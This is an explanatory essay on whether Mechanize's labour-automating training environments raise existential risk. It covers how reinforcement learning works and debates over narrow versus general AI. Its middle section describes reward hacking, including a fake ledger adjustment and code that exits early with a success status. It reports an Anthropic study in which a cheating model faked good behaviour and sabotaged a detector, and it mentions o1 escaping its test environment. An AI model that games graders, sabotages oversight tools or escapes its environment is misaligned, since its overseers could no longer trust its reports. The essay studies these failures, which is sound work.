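# Does Building AI to Replace Human Workers Raise or Lower Existential Risk?

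## The dispute and its terms

Some companies say they are building artificial intelligence to replace human workers. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether this makes a global catastrophe more or less likely. Their disagreement became public in April 2025, when Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, and proposed to automate the whole economy. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures the capabilities of AI models and tries to forecast their effects on the economy and society. Critics of the plan replied that an AI system able to do everybody's job would need the same skills that make AI dangerous. At least one researcher who also worries about those dangers welcomed the project, because he thought practical automation was a safer goal than a race to build machines that outthink everyone.

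### The company and its aim

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave their company's goal as "the full automation of the economy". They planned to help improve AI models by supplying simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would cover everything people do at their jobs, including using a computer, finishing long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinating with colleagues, and changing priorities when interrupted. In their account, the models of early 2025 were unreliable, lost track of long material, struggled to act on their own and could not carry out long-term plans.

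The founders were betting that most of the value of AI lies in ordinary jobs, and much less in "geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that do the work of brilliant scientists. To show the size of the market, they added up wages, which come to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The price of a task would presumably fall once software could do it cheaply, so sellers of automation could earn less than employers now pay in wages. The totals also include the wages of builders, nurses and drivers, whose work needs a body. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Fortune's report on the launch, quotes Besiroglu as saying that the immediate focus was white-collar work.

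The backers were former GitHub head Nat Friedman, investor Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's then chief scientist Jeff Dean, AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. Dean appears in the original announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *You Better Mechanize*, but not in the company's 2026 list of backers.

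On its website, Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds training environments, which are simulated tasks with a grader attached, and sells them to the leading AI labs. A lab has its model attempt a task in the environment, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and the model learns from the grade, which serves as its reward. Mechanize doesn't train models itself and plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, it started with software engineering because a grader can check code. Its stated long-term goal is still to automate "all valuable work in the economy".

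In August 2026, The Next Web relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively. That sum covered the whole arrangement, including salaries and licence fees, and was not a price for the company, which had about 35 staff and had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly went with him. Mechanize continues to operate under a new chief executive.

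The deal is some evidence that the environments improve models, since a large lab discussed paying three times the startup's valuation, though a company that is behind its rivals in coding may also overpay. The engineers who moved to Google now work mostly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final tuning. They used to supply the makers of general-purpose models and now help build one, so any judgement on the Mechanize project has to consider both activities.

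### Why the launch caused anger

Much of the public criticism concerned jobs. Besiroglu replied, in remarks that Dyos reported, that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform. If wages did fall, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The claim about wages is hard to reconcile with the company's aim, because full automation would leave no such roles. The claim about other income depends on who owns the assets and whether governments keep paying welfare. Both are questions about distribution, and a person could worry a lot about them without expecting a catastrophe.

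People who worry about AI risk had another complaint, and thezvi collected their first reactions. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, respected the founders' earlier work but saw Mechanize as another entrant in the race to build AI as able as a human. He expected it to contribute directly to "intelligence runaway and disaster". The researcher Jan Kulveit compared pursuing full automation as soon as possible with doing the same for superintelligence. He thought people in both cases were rushing towards a goal with no sensible plan for the consequences. He had in mind gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles in the economy, government and culture. Adam Scholl called Mechanize's aim one of the most harmful he could think of and asked the founders, apparently in earnest, whether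 they were unworried about existential risk or expected faster progress to help.

The founders' background added to the criticism. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI, complained that people in AI safety are good at finding the levers of power over AI, and that somebody then always pulls them as soon as possible. His example was evaluations, which test what a model can do. A test that warns the public about a dangerous skill also gives laboratories a target, and Ngo noted that researchers inside the labs say a lack of good tests limits their progress. The founders had learned to measure AI at an institute whose work served the public, and they were about to sell measurement to the companies that build AI. Some critics, including Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, went further and accused Besiroglu of treachery. That charge depends on what the founders owed and to whom,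 and has no bearing on whether their project is dangerous.

These reactions are short posts written within days of the announcement. They give reasons but no evidence, and they do not all use "risk" or "capabilities" to mean the same thing.

### What the words mean

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lasting loss of control to AI counts even if everyone survives it. Mass unemployment by itself does not, because societies can recover from it. It would count only if it led to a condition that people could no longer reverse, for instance because they had lost the economic and political power they needed to object. Kulveit's worry is therefore about existential risk in a way that a forecast of lower wages is not.

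Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. Mechanize does capabilities work in this sense, since its product teaches models to do tasks they could not do before, or could not do well. But that classification is very little evidence about existential risk, since writing a stronger chess program is also capabilities work and few people worry about it.

The chess program is harmless largely because it is specialised: it is competent in one domain, and nobody can readily adapt it to another. A general-purpose model is useful for many unrelated tasks. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are the standard example, since the same model can draft a contract, translate a poem and correct a program. Many systems fall between the two and are hard to classify, and how to classify Mechanize's work was one of the first points of disagreement.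 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the company because he wanted stronger pushes towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence, and he saw automating labour as a step in that direction. Ngo objected that he had hardly ever heard a company pitch a less specialised product. He argued that if long tasks without clear criteria for success count as narrow, the word no longer means anything.

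An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction. A system that finds a flight, pays for it and books another if the airline cancels is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. Most jobs consist of long chains of such steps, so replacing a worker, rather than just helping one, requires an agent. Agents also raise a safety concern because they may act on a mistake before anyone checks, whereas a mistaken recommendation has no effect until a person follows it.

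Most of the critics ultimately fear superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the two sides expect it at very different times. As thezvi reports their position, the Mechanize founders did not expect superintelligence before 2045, while most people at the major labs expected it sooner. This gap in forecasts explains a good part of the dispute. Software that does the accounts looks like ordinary office software to someone who thinks superintelligence is twenty years away, but someone who expects it within a few years sees the same software as one of the last steps toward it.

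Differential technological development is the policy principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Under this principle, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed, so someone who accepts it can consistently want one branch of AI to go faster and another to go slower.

### Pace, risk and worth

People who argue about Mechanize tend to conflate three questions: whether the project changes the pace of AI, whether that changes existential risk, and whether the change in risk is worth accepting for the project's benefits.

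The question of pace is about the project's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Aguirre's post shows how easy this is to overlook. It said that many of the biggest companies on Earth are already pursuing the automation of labour, and also that he expected Mechanize to contribute to disaster. These may both be true, but the more effort those companies are making, the less one startup can add. Mechanize's founders have argued that full automation is coming whatever any one company does, yet they also want its benefits "as soon as possible". If Mechanize makes no difference to the date, it neither does harm by hastening automation nor brings abundance sooner. Estimates of its harms and benefits therefore have to assume the same speed-up.

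"Pace" can also mislead by suggesting that all of AI advances at a single speed. More money going into the field no longer troubles thezvi, who cares instead about which capabilities a company advances. He regards data that teaches AI systems to do jobs as dual-use, meaning it serves both helpful and dangerous ends. A project could therefore barely change the overall rate of progress and still bring one important skill forward by some months.

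Even if Mechanize does speed something up, informed people disagree about whether existential risk would rise or fall. According to thezvi, the answer depends largely on when superintelligence arrives, because practical automation mostly brings everyday benefits if it is far off, while faster progress leaves less time to prepare if it is near. Kulveit's objection does not depend on that date, since people could lose their influence to ordinary AI systems if enough of these systems did enough of the work. Mechanize's founders think the danger of a violent AI takeover is much smaller than their critics believe.

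People who agree on the size of the risk may still disagree about whether it is worth taking. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that a project raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never exist. The project may also bring cures and higher incomes sooner, and a person who is ill today may weigh those benefits against the risk differently from a person who thinks mainly of the distant future. Measuring AI systems cannot settle this disagreement, because it is a moral one. There is also the question of consent, since a company that takes such a risk does so on behalf of everyone.

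The first question is how a project affects the pace of AI, because a project that changes neither the speed nor the direction of AI cannot change the risk. Any estimate of that effect has to start from the product: how a simulated workplace becomes a skill in a model, whether that skill is narrow or general, how much one supplier adds to what the labs would have done anyway, and whether automating ordinary jobs also speeds up AI research. The second question is how the project could raise or lower risk through its effects on human control over institutions, the possible safety benefits of early automation, and the balance between protective and dangerous technologies. The benefits of speed come last because they have to be weighed against an estimate of the risk, and a project that does not raise the risk does not need them as a justification.

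## How simulated workplaces become AI capabilities

Mechanize's product has no effect until a lab trains a model with it. Judging the project therefore means following a simulated task from the engineer who builds it, through the training run, to the people who use the model.

### From a score to a skill

Learning from graded attempts is called reinforcement learning. Labs buy environments and tasks for this training, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and simulated programs that respond to them. A task adds a written instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

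Suppose a lab wants its model to learn bookkeeping. The environment is a copy of an accounting program, with the books of an invented company and a folder of bank statements. The March ledger shows $1,840 more than the bank does because it omits a $1,500 payment to a supplier and $340 in bank charges. The model's task is to find the reason for the difference and correct the books. When the model stops, the grader compares the two balances and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

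The lab runs the model on this task 16 times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model chooses each step partly at random. Four end with matching balances. In the other 12, the model typically finds the supplier's payment but misses the charges and stops.

The average score is 4/16, or 0.25. A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt with its group's average, so a success is 0.75 above the average and a failure is 0.25 below it. GRPO usually then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.43, which gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The training program uses these numbers to adjust the model's weights, the billions of values that determine its output. This makes every step in a successful attempt slightly more likely and every step in a failed attempt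 slightly less likely.

If the successful attempts went through the bank statement line by line and the failed ones didn't, training makes the model more likely to go line by line. But the score doesn't show which step made the difference, so training reinforces a pointless click in a successful attempt just as much. Over many tasks, the effects of such accidents should mostly cancel out, while habits that keep leading to success grow stronger.

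If all 16 attempts had passed, or all had failed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task. The right level of difficulty is therefore a large part of what suppliers sell. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested that a lab might drop a task once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time. So suppliers must keep finding work that the best models can only just do. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a startup that simulates financial work. He told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that his environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful.

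The method is also expensive, because a pass or a fail conveys at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), who had expensive tasks to sell, used this sort of expense to argue against buying cheap ones. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 each time a lab trains on the task. Using the task five times would cost $2,400 in computing, most of which would be wasted if the task were a badly made $100 one. Their $15 was the price that customers paid for the model Grok 4, so it overstates the cost to any lab that couldn't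 have sold the same computing time. They predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000, with rare prices of $20,000 for very complex software tasks.

Labs can also use an environment to get a single good attempt at a task, then train the model to imitate it. This is easier to arrange than large-scale reinforcement learning, and one startup founder says it appeals more to labs that are behind. Labs can do it during mid-training, the stage that the engineers who left Mechanize for Google now work on. Suppliers often can't tell whether a customer is using their environments for imitation or reinforcement learning.

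### Mechanize's method and its forecast

In *What working at Mechanize is like*, a page for job applicants, Mechanize compares a task to a take-home test for a programmer. One engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish and spends about a week on it. Coding agents write most of the code, and the engineer spends much of the time reading transcripts to find out why the best current models fail the task. The company accepts a task only if the failures show that the model lacks an important capability. For instance, a model might resolve an ambiguity itself when it should have asked the colleagues affected by the decision.

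The grader usually combines ordinary software tests with a second language model that checks the work against a list of criteria. The tests are consistent, but they require the engineer to specify the solution in detail. A language model can judge more varied solutions, though it may give the same work different marks. Mechanize says correcting graders takes more time than any other part of the job.

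The founders expect a much larger change in how labs train models. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model that could take on new tasks after seeing only a few examples. Earlier models needed separate training for each task. The founders argue that reinforcement learning is still at that earlier stage, since labs train on narrow sets of tasks and the resulting skills fail on other tasks. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work, and how general the product is depends on whether skills do carry over in this way.

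The founders estimate the amount of practice from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes per problem without a break. This reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as the leading labs use for a model's first broad training would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times as many, which corresponds to about 6,000 years of human work. Since nobody knows how often future runs will repeat each task, the founders settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They compare this to the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

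Nobody could write that much practice material from scratch, so they propose to take it from existing software. In replication training, the model receives a detailed specification and has to build a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, such as a 10,000-line encryption tool. A grader can then check the copy's behavior against the original's. To succeed, the model must follow long instructions precisely, detect its own mistakes, and keep going through work that might take a person months.

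The founders concede that thorough tests are hard to write, even with an original to compare against, and that programmers rarely have to copy existing software exactly. They also doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all labour, since a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software. The forecast therefore gives no direct route to the company's stated goal, and the founders describe replication training as a bridge to a later method they don't specify.

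The forecast also fits awkwardly with how the company works. If each of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff finished a task every week, they would make about 1,700 a year. To reach a total of 10,000 years of human labour, each task would have to stand for about six years. Many of the tasks on the job page, such as looking for faults in a newly added feature or questioning a simulated client, have no original program to copy. Other suppliers can add to the total, and Mechanize says it already automates part of task-making. But on this evidence, its business in 2026 was closer to careful handwork than to the mass production its founders had forecast.

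### The buyers

Mechanize doesn't name its customers on its website, but Dataconomy reported in 2025 that it was working with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Other suppliers also sell to AI labs. Wu told Shao that four of the top five American labs with closed models pay Halluminate, which has nine employees and annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, or around $50 million. These figures come from Wu himself, the company's chief executive, who gave them while announcing a funding round.

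Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing VC expects spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would probably still leave it well short of $1 billion. Wing VC has invested in a supplier and so gains little by making the market look small, which makes its lower figure more believable, but the $1 billion may have included kinds of environment that Wing VC left out. Even the larger sum is small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

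Something that takes a small share of the budget can still limit progress. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the training-data company Mercor, claims that models can now learn nearly any task that somebody can define and score, and that the shortage is of environments to practise in. Mercor had just bought a company that makes these environments when he wrote this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Barber and Denain's interviewees, some of whom work at labs, described many badly made environments, including buggy copies of websites, and a shortage of people who could manage the experts and check their work.

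Many companies are competing to build simulated workplaces for AI. Plato, which copies jobs in customer support, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration, raised $16 million in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). It plans to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, had raised $43 million in March for what Lazarus (2026) describes as gyms for AI agents in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*. Fleet, which sells copies of popular office programs, reached a valuation of $750 million (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million and counts insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its backers (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

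Older data companies also compete. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* is a catalogue of ready-made environments and datasets for coding, office work and other fields. Shao reports that nearly half of the company's new data-training projects involve environments. The labs also build their own environments, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training plans secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that the labs had recently been doing much more of this.

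The terms of sale affect how far a skill spreads. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. Without exclusivity, the supplier can sell the same task to several competing labs, so one engineer's week of work may help train several of the world's most capable models.

### A product that leaves the model alone

Many firms automate office work without changing a model's weights. For example, a company that sells invoice processing to employers might rent access to a lab's model, write instructions for it, connect it to the customer's accounting program and have a person approve large payments. Clerks may lose their jobs as a result, perhaps sooner than they would from anything Mechanize sells. But the model itself doesn't change, so its other users gain no new ability, and the company's instructions and connections are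 lost if it closes.

A training environment for the same work has nearly the reverse effect. It replaces no clerks when it is sold, but months later the lab may release a model that processes invoices better for all its customers, including people who have never heard of the supplier. The improvement remains even if the supplier goes bankrupt. The invoice company does much less to advance AI capabilities than the environment supplier, although it would seem the more aggressive of the two if judged by jobs lost.

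Some companies both deploy AI and contribute to training it. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which sells a coding tool and can use its customers' data to build training tasks, and partnerships in which Shopify and Stripe work with OpenAI on shopping. An invoice company could likewise sell recordings of its customers' work to a lab. The important question about any such firm is whether its work feeds back into a model's training, which isn't clear from its advertising about replacing workers.

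### When the grader is wrong

In the bookkeeping example, the grader checked only whether the balances matched. Suppose that in one of the four successful attempts, the model never found the missing payment or the charges and instead entered $1,840 as an "adjustment". The books would still be wrong, but the grader would award a score of 1, and training would reinforce that attempt as strongly as the three correct ones.

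This is reward hacking, and training can amplify it quickly because the false entry passes every time, while honest work fails whenever the model overlooks an item. As the false entry becomes more common, the average score rises, and honest attempts that miss the charges fall further below it. The model can end up making the false entry in almost every attempt while the lab's charts show steady improvement.

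Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as their most important test of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. In coding tasks, a model may hack the reward by looking up a published solution, or by finding the finished repair in a later version of the project that the engineer forgot to remove. Plato says it checks how an agent reached its result, including whether the agent followed the rules. In the bookkeeping task, such a grader would look for the two missing entries as well as the right balance.

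But a stricter grader can fail good work. Mechanize describes one that required a specific parameter name the model couldn't have known. In another case, the model scored zero because it interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently and saved its work to its own copy of a project. Training on such results pushes a model away from sound solutions, so the engineer has to guard against failing good work as well as passing bad work.

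A model that learns to cheat in training may also learn worse behavior. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. They took a model that had finished its first broad training and taught it about particular cheats, in some runs through invented documents and in others through its instructions. Then they trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat made the test program quit early with the code for success, so the grader recorded a pass for work the model hadn't done.

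The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend, although nobody had trained it to behave badly on those tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful purposes. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was in about half of the responses. They also had it work as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, and the detectors it produced were 65 per cent as effective as those from a normal model.

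The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, in which a model learns from ratings of its replies in conversation. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent. This matters especially for labour-replacing AI, because agents do that work. A lab that tested the model only in conversation would have missed the problem.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the harm came less from the cheating itself than from what the model had learned to associate with it, since cheating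 mostly didn't lead to wider bad behaviour when it was permitted.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked environments where the cheats would work. But the environments were real, and a model can read about similar tricks in ordinary internet text. The experiment shows that a faulty grader can cause harm beyond wasted money, at least under conditions that a careless lab might reproduce.

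The quality of environments therefore affects safety as well as capabilities, and a supplier with careful graders deserves some credit for both. Labs already have a commercial reason to pay for such graders, since a model that fakes its results is a poor worker. But a grader that catches false accounting entries also teaches the model to do the books properly, so a lab can't get the safety benefit without the gain in capability. The supplier's care also isn't enough on its own, because the lab decides what to tell the model during training and whether to test it as an agent before release.

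## Whether labour-replacing AI is narrow or general

The worry about existential risk depends on how far skills learned for one job carry over to other tasks, and people began arguing about that as soon as Mechanize launched. If training a model on bookkeeping improved only its bookkeeping, Mechanize's work would be roughly like writing a stronger chess program. Clerks might lose their jobs, but it would be hard to explain how humanity could lose control.

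### The argument over "specialised"

In the posts that thezvi collected, Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed with critics who objected to Mechanize simply because it added people to capabilities work. He said he favoured automating labour and opposed only particular directions in AI, especially when companies race towards them. A commenter named Siebe replied that the announcement seemed to describe general, agentic AI that could work over long periods. Ngo thought the skills on Mechanize's list included the most direct paths to superintelligence. He also expected autonomy to be the last part of human-level AI to arrive, which would mean that Mechanize was working on the capability that limits progress towards it.

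Siebe and Ngo read the announcement correctly. An accountant, a hospital manager and an army officer all have to change their priorities when a plan fails, and a model that learns to do this well could use the skill in any of their jobs. But the dispute was about whether Mechanize was an example of specialised AI, and nobody in the exchange objected to Ó hÉigeartaigh's preference for that kind of AI.

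Kulveit thought Mechanize's product would be a complement to raw cognition rather than a substitute for it. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Suppose a very clever model loses track of its work after an hour. Employers can use it only for short tasks, so they would pay little extra for a cleverer one. If the model could keep going for a week, extra cleverness would be worth more to them because it would improve a whole week's work, and labs would have more reason to race for it. A separate payroll program would be a substitute, because a company that owns one has less need for a clever general model.

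This argument is about what the labs can sell, so it holds even if training a model on bookkeeping doesn't improve its mathematics. thezvi agreed with Kulveit and added that the data might also make models more intelligent in general, by making their training more varied. This second claim is about how learning works, and experiments can test it.

### Four ways to limit a system

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest plan for specialised AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought people imagine advanced AI as a single mind because they model it on themselves. He proposed thinking in terms of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract fits this definition, but making a company succeed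 does not, because the work is never finished.

Drexler argued that many AI services could together do everything a general intelligence could do, without any one of them being general. Other AI systems that specialise in designing, training and testing can build new services when they are needed. Because the development process can take on new tasks in this way, the finished services don't need to.

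This arrangement is safe largely because each system's abilities are limited. Abilities that a task doesn't require still use memory and computing power, so developers who optimise a system for one task tend to remove them. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a bus built to carry many passengers can't set a speed record. Developers can also control what information a system receives. Drexler wants each service to have a bounded task, but it may still need broad knowledge, as a good translator does. Separate services can check each other, with one proposing a plan and a competitor criticising it.

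Drexler considered training agents on open-ended human tasks in simulated human surroundings, and concluded that it need not conflict with his plan. Mechanize's product is close to this. He argued that learning a human skill doesn't give a system human ambitions, and that developers could extract the skill into a compact system that does one bounded job. He added that such training has special risks, because an agent that acts flexibly among people could be used for anything from political manipulation to war. His defence of the training depends on developers extracting the skill, which Mechanize doesn't control. Its customers can leave the skill in the general model, and they have a commercial reason to do so.

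In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting what AI does rather than what it knows. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that warned about superintelligent AI. His example of such a limited AI was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can. In a longer extract in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky describes a tool as a program that calculates which action would score best on some measure and then explains the result to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a system which only displays its conclusions has no reason to deceive anyone. Such a tool could have expert knowledge of every subject,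 so it could be far more general than one of Drexler's services.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a related idea called "Scientist AI". It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty in probabilities instead of committing to a single theory too early. Training would reward the system for explaining the world rather than for imitating or pleasing people. Researchers could consult it, and it could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Scientist AI was a research proposal, not a working system on the scale of those the labs sell. It would also be of little use to an employer who wants to replace a worker, because it only answers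 questions.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which appeared a month before Mechanize launched, locates the danger in systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its scheme allows a system to be general or to act on its own, but not to combine all three. A system is strong in autonomy if it can do many-step tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

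Aguirre would regulate AI according to how many of these properties it has. Developers could train a system that is strong in one of them without special conditions. They would have to register with a national authority to train one that is strong in two, and the authority would have to approve a safety plan before they trained one that is strong in all three. He would also hold developers liable for any harm from a system with all three, even if they had been careful. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for an exemption. He counts a system as passive only if modest changes wouldn't enable it to act much on its own, so a developer couldn't qualify by switching off a feature that the customer can switch on again.

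Aguirre's most important claim about labour-replacing AI is that the combination of all three makes people effective and would let digital systems replace them wholesale. If he is right, a company can stay out of the danger zone while automating particular jobs, but not while automating work in general. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he recommends narrow systems, general systems that only advise, and combinations of simpler parts that people can monitor. He expects even these to displace a lot of labour, so his proposal would not save most jobs as they are now and would only partly reassure someone who opposes Mechanize because of unemployment.

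### Pressure to let the tool act

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If people take up a fraction *h* of a task's original time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed it up by at most 1/*h*, so an overseer who accounts for half the time limits the speed-up to a factor of two. As the machine improves, the person becomes the main cause of delay, and the owner gains more by removing them. Customers also want the outcome itself. They would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent directions.

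Human oversight can slow work down, and it can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, human players left most of the play to the machine and chose among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including mouse slips, were increasingly deciding games. An office may reach the same stage when its staff can no longer tell whether the software's advice is good and approve whatever it suggests.

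Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run next, when to consult an outside source and how long to think. The best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to give advice. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

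Other critics doubt that AI tools would remain tools even if customers wanted them to. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that is asked for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, and an unusually capable one, so the best plan may be to have it do the work. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training models to solve harder problems makes them more driven, whether or not their developers intend it. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

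These arguments are a strong reply to Karnofsky. He was right that programmers could separate advice from action, but customers pay to have the two joined, and businesses now deploy language models as agents. The proof about intelligence establishes less, because it compares the abilities of the best agent and the best tool, not how safely people can control them. It may also matter little in practice, because a language model gets much of its ability from predicting existing text, before it takes any actions. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents.

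Gwern's arguments are weaker against Drexler, because Drexler's services include agents. A delivery robot that finds its own way and avoids pedestrians is an agent with a bounded job. Drexler argues that buyers want particular services, and that no particular service needs every ability. Gwern's economic argument shows that a delivery firm will pay for a robot that acts without a supervisor, but not that it will pay extra for one that can also audit the firm's accounts.

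A bigger problem for Drexler is that developers changed how they build AI after he wrote. His report predates GPT-3, and he seems to assume that developers would train a separate system for each task. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and training a capable system for any one of them from scratch costs $1 billion. Automating everything then costs $100 billion. If one general model costs $10 billion and adapting it costs $50 million per task, the total is only $15 billion. Once a company has paid for the general model, each new task is cheap to automate, and the model already has the unneeded abilities that Drexler expected developers to eliminate.

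Running costs still support Drexler's view to some extent. A company that answers a billion simple questions a year may save money by training a small model to copy a large one on those questions, then using the small one instead. The AI in everyday use could therefore look much as Drexler described it, with thousands of cheap specialists. But these would be trained to copy a few very general models, which are the ones that worry people who fear a loss of control.

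### A narrow system can still be dangerous

Biological design tools are a clear example. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones, often for medicine, but they can't write an email or make a plan. In 2023 Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that chatbots might help more people cause harm that experts can already cause, whereas design tools might increase the harm an expert can do.

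In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues used genome models called Evo to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The experiment shows that a model without general intelligence can help to produce a working virus that doesn't exist in nature. It is far from showing that AI can design a pandemic, because viruses of this kind don't infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution.

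A narrow design tool has no goals and can't escape, but a person could misuse it, and an AI agent with access to a laboratory could use it too. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to distinguish tools that are dangerous because of how people use them from systems that act on their own. Narrowness protects well against losing control of an AI system but does little to prevent misuse, so a specialised product still needs its own safety assessment.

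Many narrow AI systems, each harmless on its own, could together still cause the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit fears, so splitting the work among them doesn't answer his objection.

### How far skills carry over

Mechanize's founders expect varied training to produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar work. Experiments from 2025 support a more mixed picture.

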